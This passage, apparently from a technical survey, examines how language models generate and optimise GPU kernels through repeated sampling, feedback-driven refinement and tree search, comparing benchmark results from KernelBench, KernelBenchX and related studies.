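Kazdan and colleagues developed this idea into a forecasting method. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, to the success counts of all the tasks, then average $1-(1-p)^k$ over it. They also use most of their draws on the hardest tasks, because success at large $k$ depends almost entirely on those with $p$ near zero. In their tests, the forecasts were closer to the success rates measured with 10,000 draws per problem than those from the usual method, which fits a straight line to the logarithms. The method assumes that every draw is fresh and has the same $p$, so it does not apply once a model sees the compiler's errors.

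More recent models show the same spread in difficulty. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved 26.0% of LiveCodeBench problems with one draw and 34.4% with 16. If every problem had $p = 0.26$, 16 draws would have solved 99%. The model evidently solves some problems nearly every time and most others almost never.

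Training can raise a model's success rate with one draw but lower it with many. Xu and colleagues rewarded a model when its programs gave the same outputs as most of its other candidates. With this reward, a standard training method raised success with one draw from 26.0% to 27.8%, but lowered success with 16 draws from 34.4% to 30.9%, because the candidates had become more alike. A modified method, which only discouraged the programs that agreed least with the rest, raised success to 36.7% with one draw and 46.3% with 16.

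Whether to buy more draws or a stronger model depends on the same distribution. Using 2024 models and prices, Brown and colleagues solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite problems with five attempts each from DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for $10.80 in total, and 24.0% with one attempt each from GPT-4o, for $39. But on contest programming, the larger Llama 3 model nearly always beat the smaller one at equal computation. The stronger model is the better purchase where a weak model's $p$ is practically zero, as on the 34 convolutions.

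### Correct kernels and fast kernels

So far, each program has counted only as a success or a failure. Drawing more kernels raises the chance that at least one is correct, up to a limit of 100%, and also makes the best one faster. Du, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *AdaExplore*. They had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, write Triton kernels, timed them against eager PyTorch on an NVIDIA A6000, and capped each speedup at 10×.

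| | Level 2, one draw | Level 2, 50 draws | Level 3, one draw | Level 3, 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a correct kernel | 22% | 87% | 22% | 92% |
| Tasks with a speedup above 2 | 3% | 17% | 0% | 4% |
| Average speedup | 0.34 | 1.69 | 0.21 | 0.97 |
| Average speedup divided by share correct | 1.5 | 1.9 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

The last row roughly estimates how fast the correct kernels were, assuming that failed tasks count as zero in the average speedup. They almost certainly do on Level 2. One draw gave a speedup above 1.2 on 9% of the tasks there, so an average over only the 22% with a correct kernel would be at least 0.49, but the reported average is 0.34. Under this assumption, most of the fivefold rise in average speedup came from finding correct kernels for more tasks. On Level 3 nearly all of the rise did, and after 50 draws the typical correct kernel was still no faster than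 PyTorch's.

To see what more draws do for speed, consider the best of $k$ correct candidates. Its speedup is at most $v$ only if all $k$ speedups are at most $v$. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) writes this as

$$\Pr(\text{best of } k \le v) = \Pr(\text{one draw} \le v)^k$$

and the average of the best over many repetitions is the expected maximum. Suppose a model's correct kernels for some task come in three kinds. Seventy per cent are naive and have a speedup of 0.8, 25% are tidier and reach 1.2, and 5% fuse the operations and reach 3.

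| Draws | Chance of drawing a fused kernel | Expected best speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.9 |
| 50 | 92% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.0 |

The average kernel in this example scores about the same as the baseline, and the best of 50 is nearly three times as fast as the baseline. After that the curve is flat, because the model never writes a kernel more than three times as fast. A curve estimated from real data also levels off, but at the best value in the sample, even if the model could occasionally do better, as *Show Your Work* (2019) notes.

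How fast the maximum grows depends on the upper tail of the distribution, which holds the rare, very fast kernels. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) applies the standard theory of extremes to repeated draws. If the values follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the maximum of $k$ draws rises very slowly, roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log k}$. On average, the best of 10 lies 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 lies 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 lies 3.2 above. With a mean speedup of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, those are speedups of 1.3, 1.5 and 1.65. The maximum grows faster if the distribution has a heavy tail, in which extreme values are much more common. If the chance of exceeding $x$ falls as $1/x^2$, for example, ten times as many draws roughly triple the best value.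 If the values have an upper limit, the maximum approaches it.

An algorithm's memory traffic and arithmetic set a minimum running time for every kernel that uses it, and a different algorithm can have a lower minimum. Speedups on a single task are therefore likely to form clusters, as in the invented example, and extra draws help when they reach a rare, faster cluster. In KernelBench's diagonal-matrix task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the row-scaling shortcut, and its kernel ran 13 times as fast as eager PyTorch, a speedup that tuning a general matrix multiplication would be unlikely to reach.

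Current systems show that kernels for some tasks can be made much faster. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that its kernels ran 4.40 times as fast as the official baseline on November 11, 2026, as a geometric mean over 209 public leaderboard problems. On one of its quantization problems, the best speedup rose from 6.25 to 27.36. These speedups are much larger than the 2025 scores, but they don't come from independent draws, because the system improves on its own earlier work. Part of any maximum also comes from lucky timing measurements, and Yano and colleagues show that extra draws can even make the chosen answer worse when the scorer is imperfect.

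### A curve that is flat after 16 draws

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) reports much quicker progress on KernelBench than Ouyang and colleagues found. Barnes used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with about 120 billion parameters, and counted a kernel as a success if it was correct and faster than the baseline.

| Draws | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 53.3% | 72.4% | 89.5% | 98.2% | 99.9% |

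These figures come from two runs on five Level 1 tasks, numbers 4, 5, 12, 14 and 15. If these task numbers match KernelBench's public list, the tasks multiply a matrix by a vector, a single number, a diagonal matrix and two kinds of triangular matrix. The last three involve matrices with many zeros, which a kernel can skip. With so few tasks, the 95% interval for a single draw runs from 20% to 100%.

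The curve flattens early partly because Barnes had already trained the model by reinforcement learning on 80 other Level 1 tasks, until 98.4% of its kernels were correct, so very few draws were wasted on programs that did not compile. The five tasks also include none like the 34 convolutions, so no group of nearly impossible tasks lowers the average. The score measures only whether a kernel beats the baseline, so it would stay at 100% even if the best kernel kept getting faster.

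Even so, the curve looks too good. An average of 99.9% over five tasks at 16 draws means that no task fails more than 0.5% of the time, so $p$ must be at least 28% on every task. But elsewhere in the paper Barnes gives success rates for the same model on the same tasks, from 32 draws each, and two of them are 3% and 9%. At those rates, 16 draws would solve about 84% of the tasks and 64 draws about 97%. The best kernels for tasks 4 and 5 also had speedups of 860x and 192x, and gains that large over PyTorch's tuned kernels probably reflect a fault in the baseline timing or the checker.

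The result on all 20 held-out Level 1 tasks is more informative. With 64 draws per task, the model solved 18. On one of the other two, every kernel was correct but the best speedup was 1.00, because the baseline calls a library routine that NVIDIA has already optimised. More draws would not help there, since the distribution of speedups has no upper tail. On the other task, no kernel was correct, because $p$ was too small for 64 draws to produce one.

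The paper's title refers to a rule for choosing among correct kernels without timing them all. The rule picks the kernel with the highest surprisal, which is the one the model gave the lowest probability. Barnes argues that common code is probable and expert code is rare, so the least probable correct kernel should tend to be fast. On the five tasks, this rule picked a kernel faster than the baseline 80% of the time, against 59% for a random correct kernel and 50% for the most probable one. But the evidence for the gap between 80% and 50% is weak, since it rests on ten cases and a sign test gives a $p$-value of 0.125. Over 550 correct kernels, probability and speed had almost no correlation. The rule would matter mainly where timing is slow.

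Barnes also used the draws to update the model's weights during the test instead of keeping the best kernel. In one run the share of successful candidates rose from 37.5% to 42.5% after two updates, then fell to 36.3% after the third. He attributes the fall to a loss of variety, which Xu and colleagues also saw in training. Variety was already low on 11 of the 20 tasks, mostly convolutions and normalisations. On these the model kept producing much the same template, and the chosen kernels had speedups of only 1.00 to 1.22.

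## Revising a program from compiler, test and profiler output

Independent sampling uses the checker only to choose among finished kernels. If one kernel fails to compile because the model invented a function name, the next may contain the same error. In a refinement turn, the model receives its earlier program along with the checker's results and writes a new version. This takes at least as much computation as a new independent sample because the prompt is longer, so it is worthwhile only if the tools' output makes the next attempt better than an independent sample.

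### One turn of the loop

The loop that Ouyang and colleagues ran on KernelBench has five steps:

1. The model reads the PyTorch program and writes a complete replacement with its own kernels.
2. The checker compiles the code. If this fails, it saves the compiler's messages and goes straight to step 5.
3. It tests the kernel, which may crash or never finish, and times it if the output is correct.
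4. PyTorch's profiler breaks the running time down by operation.
5. A script writes the next prompt from the original task, the latest program and the results, which are either raw error text or, for a correct kernel, its running time in milliseconds.

Ouyang and colleagues ran ten turns and counted a task as solved if any turn produced a correct kernel faster than PyTorch's. Later turns often break a kernel that worked, so a loop has to keep its best version. An early version of the loop in Tsou and Wu's *Correct First, Fast Second* (2026) could submit a broken final program even when an earlier one had compiled. One of their generated kernels also hung and blocked a worker for 14 hours, because Python cannot interrupt a running GPU kernel. They now run each candidate in a separate process and kill it after 240 seconds.

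The prompt also grows with every turn if it keeps the whole history. The system in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) gives the model only its latest program, the feedback on that program, and a summary of earlier changes written by a second model. It also truncates long compiler messages.

### How much each signal reveals

A compiler error is the most specific kind of feedback. In one of Tsou and Wu's runs, the model included a made-up header on line 7 of a file, and the compiler's error message gave the line number and the header's name.

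A crash is harder to trace. When a kernel reads or writes outside its memory, the error may surface only at a later, unrelated call (Li, Fazzini and colleagues, 2026, *CUDA Beaver*). If a kernel never finishes, the only feedback in KernelBench's prompt is that it timed out.

A failed comparison shows only that the numbers differ. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBenchX*, describe a Triton kernel that should average the exponentials of a list. Triton loads data in blocks of fixed size, and this kernel filled the positions past the end of the list with zeros before taking exponentials. Since $e^0 = 1$, each empty position added 1 to the total. Suppose the list has 900 values from a standard normal distribution and the block holds 1,024. The 124 empty positions raise the average by 124/900, or about 0.14, so the kernel returns about 1.79 when the right answer is about 1.65. Those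 two numbers don't identify the line that loads the data as the cause, and each line is reasonable by itself. A model could calculate the 124 from the error, but only if it already suspected the padding.

The running time is also a single number, which shows whether the last change helped but not why. A profiler gives more detail. According to *KEET* (2026), NVIDIA's Nsight Compute runs each kernel several times, collects different hardware measurements on each pass, and can assign them to individual lines of source code. It can show, for example, that a kernel spends most of its time waiting for main memory at a particular line. The programmer or the model still has to choose a remedy, which might be to fuse two operations, read the data in a different order or copy part of it into shared memory.

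Li and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps models repair programs. They collected 213 broken CUDA programs with their error output, gave each model up to five attempts per program, and varied the amount of feedback. A repair counted if it was correct and ran at least 0.7 times as fast as the reference. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in their May 2026 study, repaired 31.0% of the programs with no feedback and 43.7% with the raw error output. At its best feedback setting, each of the six models in this test had a repair rate 4 to 13 percentage points higher than with no feedback.

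The wording of the feedback mattered almost as much as whether the model received any. When the script sorted the errors into categories and rewrote them as short reports, GPT-5.4's repair rate dropped to 29.1%, below its score with no feedback. Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller open model, did best with those reports. More history did not reliably help either. GPT-5.4 repaired 33.3% when it saw one earlier round and 29.1% when it saw four.

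A precise error message doesn't guarantee a repair. Judged on correctness alone, GPT-5.4 fixed 60% of the programs that began with wrong output but only 47.5% of those that began with a compile error. GLM-4.7, a weaker model, showed the reverse, fixing 7.5% of the programs with wrong output and 17.8% of those with a compile error. The two groups of programs may differ in difficulty, but a compile error can also mean that the model doesn't know the right function, and the message may not name it. Many repair loops got stuck. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the same error came back three times in a row, and in half of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, the model submitted the same program twice in a row.

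### Ten calls on KernelBench

Ouyang and colleagues separated the effects of these signals in February 2025 by comparing three conditions. The model saw only its previous program in the first, the program and its execution results in the second, and the profiler's output as well in the third. Each condition allowed ten calls per task, as did their test of repeated sampling. The table gives fast_1 with eager PyTorch on an L40S as the baseline.

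| Model | Level | One answer | Ten fresh draws | Ten turns, code only | Code and execution results | Code, results and profiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 12% | not run | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2 | 36% | not run | 44% | 62% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 | 2% | not run | 4% | 12% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 6% | 11% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 4% | 14% | 7% | 5% | 6% |
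| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 8% | 14% | 14% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 8% | 2% |

R1 gained from every addition. On Level 2, rereading its own code without feedback raised its score by 8 points, execution results added another 18, and profiler output added 10 more. The weaker models' scores changed less consistently. On Level 2, V3 scored lower with execution results than with its code alone. On Level 3, Llama's score fell from 8% to 2% when profiler output was added, though that was only a drop from four tasks to one.

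Ouyang and colleagues report that refinement beat repeated sampling in five of six cases, taking the best of three feedback conditions in each case. When the model gets all the feedback every time, refinement wins four cases, ties one and loses one, and three of the four wins are by only one or two points. The loss is by eight points, with V3 solving 14% of Level 2 with ten independent samples and 6% with ten turns of refinement. Refinement also ran at temperature zero, while the independent samples were drawn at a nonzero temperature.

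No such comparison exists for R1, the model that gained most from feedback. Its interface offered no temperature setting, so Ouyang and colleagues did not draw from it repeatedly. The nearest substitute is the code-only condition, which also uses ten calls without any information from the machine. On Level 2, R1 scored 28 points higher with feedback than in this condition. But V3 did twice as well on Level 2 with fresh draws as with code-only turns, so ten fresh draws from R1 might well have solved more than the 44% it solved with code-only turns. The advantage of feedback over sampling would then be smaller than 28 points.

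Li and colleagues compared revising with repeated sampling on newer models, at five calls per program. Revising was better for four of the seven models, by up to 9.9 points. GPT-5.4 did worse when revising, at 29.1% against 34.7% for repeated sampling. However, the revising runs used the rewritten error reports, the form of feedback that worked worst for GPT-5.4. With the raw messages, it repaired 43.7%.

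### More correct kernels or faster ones?

A task can count toward fast_1 because the model finally writes a correct kernel that happens to be fast, or because it speeds up a kernel that was already correct. Ouyang and colleagues also report how many tasks had at least one correct kernel, so we can partly distinguish the two cases for R1.

| Level | Correct, one answer | Correct, ten turns with all feedback | fast_1, one answer | fast_1, ten turns with all feedback | Share of correct tasks that beat PyTorch |
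|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 95% | 12% | 43% | 18%, then 45% |
| 2 | 62% | 92% | 36% | 72% | 58%, then 78% |
| 3 | 8% | 42% | 2% | 18% | 25%, then 43% |

Revision produced correct kernels for more tasks and also sped up some kernels that were already correct. On Level 2, which has 100 tasks, 30 more tasks gained a correct kernel and 36 more gained a fast one. If R1's first turn did as well as its single answer, at least six tasks went from a correct but slow kernel to a fast one, even if every newly correct kernel also beat PyTorch. The number could be as high as 26, since that many tasks began with a correct but slow kernel. The same reasoning gives at least three such tasks on Level 1. On Level 3, newly correct kernels could account for the whole rise in fast kernels.

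The last column gives a rougher estimate of how much of the gain came from correctness and how much from speed. If 58% of the correct Level 2 tasks had still been fast after ten turns, fast_1 would have reached 53%, so correctness accounts for about half of the rise to 72%. On Level 1 the same calculation gives 17%, so most of the rise to 43% came from faster kernels.

These figures don't prove that the model used the timings to find the slow part. A loop that reaches a correct kernel early has several turns left, and each further correct version is another chance to beat PyTorch, just as another independent sample would be. Adding the profiler to feedback that already included the kernel's total running time raised R1's fast_1 by two points on Level 1 and ten on Level 2, where the share of correct tasks also rose from 85% to 92%.

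Some runs include improvements that fast_1 doesn't count. On a Level 1 convolution, R1's first kernel took 9.1 milliseconds. Its second attempt failed to compile, and its third took 1.57 milliseconds because it spread the output channels over separate thread blocks instead of computing them one after another. R1 then tried shared memory and a faster way of reading cached data. It broke the code on four of the ten turns, repaired it each time, and reached 1.13 milliseconds on the eighth. That is eight times as fast as the first version, but PyTorch's version takes 0.47 milliseconds, so the task still counts as a failure. The tenth version was slower than the eighth, at 1.46 milliseconds.

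In other runs, the loop eventually produced a correct kernel, but it was very slow. On a Level 2 task, R1's kernels returned the wrong shape or the wrong values for nine turns. The tenth was correct but took 3.16 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for PyTorch. On a three-dimensional convolution, all ten versions compiled but had the same wrong values, although R1 solved a task that fused the same kind of convolution with other operations. Ouyang and colleagues found that kernels still incorrect after ten turns almost always had wrong output, and they suggest that a failed comparison gives the model too little detail.

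### NVIDIA's fifteen-minute loop

Also in February 2025, NVIDIA's engineers ran R1 in a loop with a time limit instead of a fixed number of turns. R1 wrote a kernel, and a verifier on an H100 analysed it and generated the next prompt (*Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling*). The engineers mainly wanted kernels for variants of attention, such as one that adds a term for the distance between two words. The loop produced an improved attention kernel in fifteen minutes, and in some cases its kernels beat those written by skilled engineers.

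On KernelBench, the loop produced numerically correct kernels for 100% of Level 1 and 96% of Level 2, though it needed more than ten minutes per task to solve most Level 1 tasks. The Level 1 result is impressive next to DeepSeek-V3's 3,400 failures on that level's 34 convolutions, but R1 is also the stronger model.

The percentages measure correctness, not speed, so a kernel thirty times slower than PyTorch's would count as a success. With Ouyang and colleagues' ten-turn loop, R1 had already written correct kernels for 95% of Level 1 tasks and 92% of Level 2 tasks, but fewer than half of those Level 1 tasks had a kernel faster than PyTorch's. NVIDIA reported no speedups for its KernelBench kernels. It also did not report testing fifteen minutes of independent sampling, so its experiment can't show how much the verifier's feedback contributed.

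### Loops that repair without speeding up

KernelBenchX, from May 2026, tests Triton kernels on 176 tasks in 15 categories, such as activations, convolutions and fused operations. Its checker also feeds in data with occasional extreme values, which exposes kernels that only work on typical inputs. Wang and colleagues compared five methods, two of which revise their programs, and followed one of those two, AMD's agent GEAK, turn by turn. GEAK used DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote four candidates per round and kept the five best earlier programs in the prompt.

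Over the rounds of refinement, the share of tasks with a kernel that compiled rose from 52.3% to 68.8%, and the share with a correct kernel rose from 18.2% to 30.7%. The average speedup of the correct kernels fell from 1.58 to 1.44. Wang and colleagues conclude that refinement improves correctness but not performance.

The fall in the average does not mean that revision made kernels slower. Kernels that became correct in the first revision averaged a speedup of 1.16, and those in the second averaged 1.32, so they pulled the average down. The percentages imply about 32 correct kernels at the start and 54 at the end. If 13 of the new ones arrived in the first revision and nine in the second, and none of the older kernels changed speed, the final average would be

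$$\frac{32 \times 1.58 + 13 \times 1.16 + 9 \times 1.32}{54} \approx 1.44$$

This split is inferred, but it reproduces the reported average. The kernels that were already correct apparently did not change in speed, which is still a poor result for a method meant to optimise them.

Few of the changes between successive versions were aimed at speed. Of 352 changes, 102 altered nothing substantial, 101 fixed masks, which mark the positions past the end of the data, and 36 fixed number types. In one task, the first version did not compile, the second matched up its inputs wrongly, and the third was correct but about 13 times slower than PyTorch. The third was slow because it computed each element's position with a chain of divisions and looked up the layout of each input separately.

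Wang and colleagues' experiment is too narrow to support their further claim that more rounds would not reverse the decline. GEAK ran for only three rounds, and they say that current loops feed back only compiler errors and failed tests. Without its kernel's running time, a model has little information for making the kernel faster.

*CUDA Beaver* shows the same bias towards slow repairs. Li and colleagues use the term "repair by degeneration" for cases where a model gets a broken kernel to pass by replacing its optimised design with a simpler, slower one. Depending on the model, 9% to 56% of the repairs that took more than one attempt ran slower than the reference. GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 55.5% to 24.5% when repairs had to match the reference's speed as well as be correct.

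### Turning measurements into advice

Loops that do report speed produce faster code. In *CudaForge* (2025), one model writes kernels and another judges them. When the judge reported only errors, 97.6% of the kernels were correct, the same share as with full feedback. When it also reported profiler readings, the kernels were faster, with an average speedup of 1.68. Together with KernelBenchX, this suggests that error messages are enough to make a kernel correct, but that a loop needs speed measurements to make it fast. *PerfAgent* (2026) found something similar in ordinary software. Test results raised correctness but not optimisation scores, and the best scores came from using tests and a profiler together.

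Profiler output helps a model more when it is selected or interpreted first than when it is pasted into the prompt whole. A profiler can produce hundreds of readings, and *CudaForge* found that a short selection worked better than the full set. In *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 15 small programs that interpret the readings before the model sees them. The system classifies a kernel as limited by memory, arithmetic or launch overhead, then runs only the relevant programs. One program recommends rewriting the kernel with a library for Tensor Core code if it uses less than 10% of the Tensor Cores' capacity and contains suitable matrix operations. On 42 KernelBench tasks, speedups were 125% higher with this advice than with raw readings, and the advice also worked better than no profiling feedback.

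The most useful measurements may differ from kernel to kernel. *Less is more* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model with four different sets of measurements on each of 128 KernelBench kernels. The best single set gave an average speedup of 1.33, and choosing the best set for each kernel gave 1.43. Wang, Liu and colleagues take the gap as evidence that kernels need different information, but some of the gap would appear even if all four sets were equally useful, because keeping the fastest of four programs raises the average. They also found that adding more measurements did not steadily improve the results.

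The benefit of profiler output also depends on the model. *KForge* (2025) gave profiler output to three reasoning models, and only GPT-5 improved consistently. With it, GPT-5 made 11% of the Level 3 tasks at least 1.5 times as fast as torch.compile, the highest share among the three models.

### A small model that cannot use the feedback

In November 2026, Tsou and Wu tested how far feedback helps a weak model. They ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 30 KernelBench tasks without further training, and compared four ways of using it on an NVIDIA V100.

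| Method | Most kernel-writing calls per task | Correct | Correct and faster than eager PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 30% | 13% |
| One answer, with a profile of the PyTorch program | 1 | 43% | 27% |
| Refinement | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Agent: planning, document search, sampling and refinement | 12 | 30% | 10% |

Refinement did no better than a single answer, and the model rarely turned a failure into a success after reading the error log. The best method used a profiler, but only once, on the original PyTorch program before the model wrote any code. Tsou and Wu also added their own rule to that method's prompt, telling the model to leave matrix multiplications and convolutions to PyTorch and fuse only the light operations around them. The rule alone might explain much of the gain, so this result is weak evidence for profiling.

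Even the correct kernels averaged slightly below PyTorch's speed, at 0.97 to 0.99 times. On the large matrix multiplications, the model's correct answers called PyTorch's own routine, which is an easy way to be correct and another reason to read a correctness rate separately from a speedup.

The agent's results came mostly from repeated sampling. It solved 3% of the tasks correctly with one candidate per turn, 27% with two, 30% with four and 33% with eight. The model also rewrote the checker's output as a diagnosis with instructions for the next attempt, and removing this step raised correctness from 30% to 37%. The diagnosis sometimes included instructions to keep reworking a kernel that already passed, whereas with the plain compiler error the model could make a small fix. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, also did better with raw error messages than with rewritten ones. However, only the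 agent solved any of the fused tasks in Level 2, and it solved three out of ten.

Tsou and Wu acknowledge that a difference of one or two tasks means little with 30 tasks and one run of each method. The jump from 3% to 27% is too large to dismiss for that reason. Tsou and Wu argue that refinement helps only when the model can act on the feedback, and contrast their result with Kevin, a 32-billion-parameter model that was trained to revise kernels and so made better use of its calls by revising. R1's steady gains on KernelBench fit this explanation, and so do DeepSeek-V3's poor results on Level 2. But on Level 1, V3 reached 19% with full feedback and 11% with fresh samples, so a model's ability to use feedback also depends on the task.

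## Tree search over candidate kernels

A refinement loop always revises its latest program, so it can use all its turns on a bad first design. Independent sampling tries many designs but never improves any of them. Tree search combines the two. It stores every candidate with its checker results, and a selection rule chooses which of them the next attempt starts from.

### Programs as nodes, revisions as edges

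Each node is a complete program that the checker can time, unlike a step in a tree of thoughts. An edge links a program to the model's revision of it, so adding an edge takes at least one model call and one checker run. The root is the reference code. A node's value is its measured speedup over the reference, so the root has a value of 1. A program that crashes or returns wrong numbers has a value of 0. The search returns the node with the highest value, which is the reference if no candidate beats it.

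Best-of-$k$ and the refinement loop are the two extreme shapes of such a tree. Best-of-$k$ always branches from the root, while a refinement loop always revises the newest program, forming a single chain. With 60 attempts, best-of-$k$ produces 60 programs that are each one revision from the reference, and the chain ends 60 revisions from it. A tree between these extremes might have ten first attempts and then 25 further revisions of each of the best two.

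The whole procedure is short:

```
tree = the reference, with value 1

each worker repeats until k attempts have started:
    parent = select(tree)
    program = the model's revision of parent, given parent's feedback
    value, feedback = check(program)      (value is 0 if incorrect)
    add program to tree, linked to parent, with its value and feedback

return the program in the tree with the highest value
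```

If `select` always returns the reference, the search is best-of-$k$. If there is one worker and `select` always returns the newest program, it is a refinement chain.

Several workers can run the loop at once. Their attempts take different lengths of time, because one kernel may fail to compile within seconds and another may need minutes of model output and timing. When a worker finishes, it adds its result to the tree and picks a new parent from the finished candidates without waiting for the others. With eight workers, the first eight attempts all start from the reference because nothing else is in the tree yet.

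Running attempts in parallel saves time but limits the depth of the search. If all attempts take equally long, 300 attempts on eight workers allow at most 38 revisions in a row, compared with 300 on one worker. A rule that always picks the same node from a given tree works badly in parallel, since every free worker will revise that node until one of its children returns. A partly random rule spreads the workers out. Workers must also avoid writing to the shared record at the same time, so *KernelArc* (2026), a system in which several specialised agents optimise a kernel together, uses file-style locks on its shared memory.

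Evaluating candidates can become the slowest step in a search. Compiling a single CUDA candidate can take tens of seconds, and a search may generate kernels ten times as fast as it can evaluate them (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One earlier search used 25,600 evaluations on an H100 to optimise one kernel. *GPU Forecasters*, the paper by Khan and colleagues, uses a language model to predict which of eight speedup ranges each candidate will fall in, so that the GPU measures only the promising ones. With an untrained 20-billion-parameter model, measuring the 1% of candidates it ranked highest found a speedup within 30% of the best available. When used during a search, the forecasts led to faster kernels on most tasks for the same number of GPU measurements.

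### Choosing the program to revise

Suppose the tree holds the reference at 1.0, a slower kernel at 0.8, a faster one at 1.4 and a fourth that returns wrong numbers and so has a value of 0. A greedy rule always revises the kernel at 1.4. A proportional rule picks program $i$ with a probability equal to its share of the total value:

$$P(i) = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j}$$

The values add up to 3.2, so the reference has a probability of 1.0/3.2, or 31%. An epsilon-greedy rule usually picks the best program, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random from the whole tree.

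| Rule | Reference (1.0) | Slower (0.8) | Faster (1.4) | Incorrect (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional | 31% | 25% | 44% | 0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | 7.5% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 7.5% |

The proportional rule becomes less selective as the tree grows. If the tree holds 200 correct kernels at about 1.0 and one at 2.0, the fast one has only a 1% chance of selection, although it is by far the best place to continue. Squaring the values before computing the shares favors faster kernels more strongly. In the earlier example, it would raise the probability for the kernel at 1.4 from 44% to 54%.

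None of these rules accounts for how often the search has already tried to improve a program. They treat a kernel at 1.4 that the model has revised twenty times without success the same as one it has never revised. Monte Carlo tree search, which became known through Go-playing programs, uses this information. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a program to revise. It then checks the new program and adds the result to the record of every node on the path back to the root. In a board game, the method estimates how good a position is by playing random moves to the end of the game. It can skip this step for kernels because the checker has already measured the program.

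The usual score is the upper confidence bound for trees, or UCT. *OptiML* (2026) uses it to search over edits to CUDA kernels. For a child $c$ of the node $p$, the score is

$$S_c = \bar{r}_c + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_p}{n_c}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_c$ is the average reward of the child and everything below it, and $n_c$ and $n_p$ are the number of times the search has visited the child and its parent. The second term is large for a child with few visits and grows slowly as the search visits its siblings. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

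Suppose three branches have rewards equal to the logarithms of the speedups 1.4, 1.0 and 0.8. Let $\alpha$ be $\sqrt{2}$, a common default, and the parent have ten visits.

| Branch | Average reward | Visits | Bonus | UCT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup 1.4 | 0.34 | 6 | 0.88 | 1.21 |
| Speedup 1.0 | 0.00 | 3 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| Speedup 0.8 | −0.22 | 1 | 2.15 | 1.92 |

The search goes to the slowest branch because it has tried that branch only once. If every branch keeps its average, the next four visits go to the slowest branch twice, then the middle one, then the fastest. This matters little in a search with thousands of visits, but a search with 50 attempts uses 6% of them on the two weaker branches.

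Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, make this objection to UCT in general. The formula's guarantees hold only for a very large number of visits. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the exploration bonus outweighs the differences in reward, which produces wide and shallow trees. One of their remedies is to make the bonus shrink faster. When a child goes from one visit to nine and the parent count is fixed, the UCT bonus falls to a third of its value and theirs falls to a fifth. They also spread the rewards out, since candidates often have nearly equal scores. With one of their settings, speedups of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10 become 0, 0.27 and 1 if they are the lowest, middle and highest in the tree.

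With Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of 128 attempts, their method solved 19.1% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, compared with 18.1% for ordinary Monte Carlo tree search. Part of that gain came from a rule that decides when a program may have more children. All the compared methods solved the same share of the easy and medium problems, probably because nearly any way of using 128 attempts finds a solution if the model can find one at all.

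Someone implementing UCT must also choose which value to pass up the tree. The average suits games, where one bad reply can lose, but a kernel search keeps only its best program. Suppose one branch has produced speedups of 0.7, 0.7 and 3.0, and another has produced 1.5 three times. The averages are 1.47 and 1.5, so passing up the average favours the second branch, while passing up the maximum favours the first, which has the fastest kernel. But the maximum is more sensitive to a single falsely high measurement, which would repeatedly draw the search back to that branch.

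There is always another way to revise a program, so a search that tried every revision before going deeper would never go deeper. Most systems therefore limit the number of children, or direct revisions, each program can have. Gai and colleagues allow at most $3\sqrt{N}$ children for a correct program with $N$ visits and $2\sqrt{N}$ for an incorrect one, because they think there are more ways to speed up a working kernel than to repair a broken one.

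### The difference from compiler autotuning

Search over kernels is much older than language models. An autotuner tries different settings of a fixed template, such as block sizes, loop orders or the amount of unrolling. A superoptimiser looks for the fastest instruction sequence that does the same job as a given one, within a fixed instruction set or a fixed list of rewrites. Both can only find programs in the search space their designers defined. Yu and colleagues identify this as the main limit of compiler frameworks such as Halide and TVM, which depend on predefined search spaces and handcrafted rules. A language model can propose any program it can write, including one that uses a different algorithm. However, many of its proposals don't compile or are wrong, whereas each step of a well-designed rewrite system keeps the program correct.

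Tree search is also used to optimize compiler schedules, the choices about how a program orders and divides its loops. *ProTuner* (2020) applied Monte Carlo tree search to schedules, with rewards from a cost model that predicts running time without running the program. On average, it found schedules with shorter predicted running times than those found by random search, greedy search or beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions at each step. The versions that also measured real running times found schedules that ran faster, even though the cost model predicted they would be slower. A kernel search with a checker measures real running times from the start.

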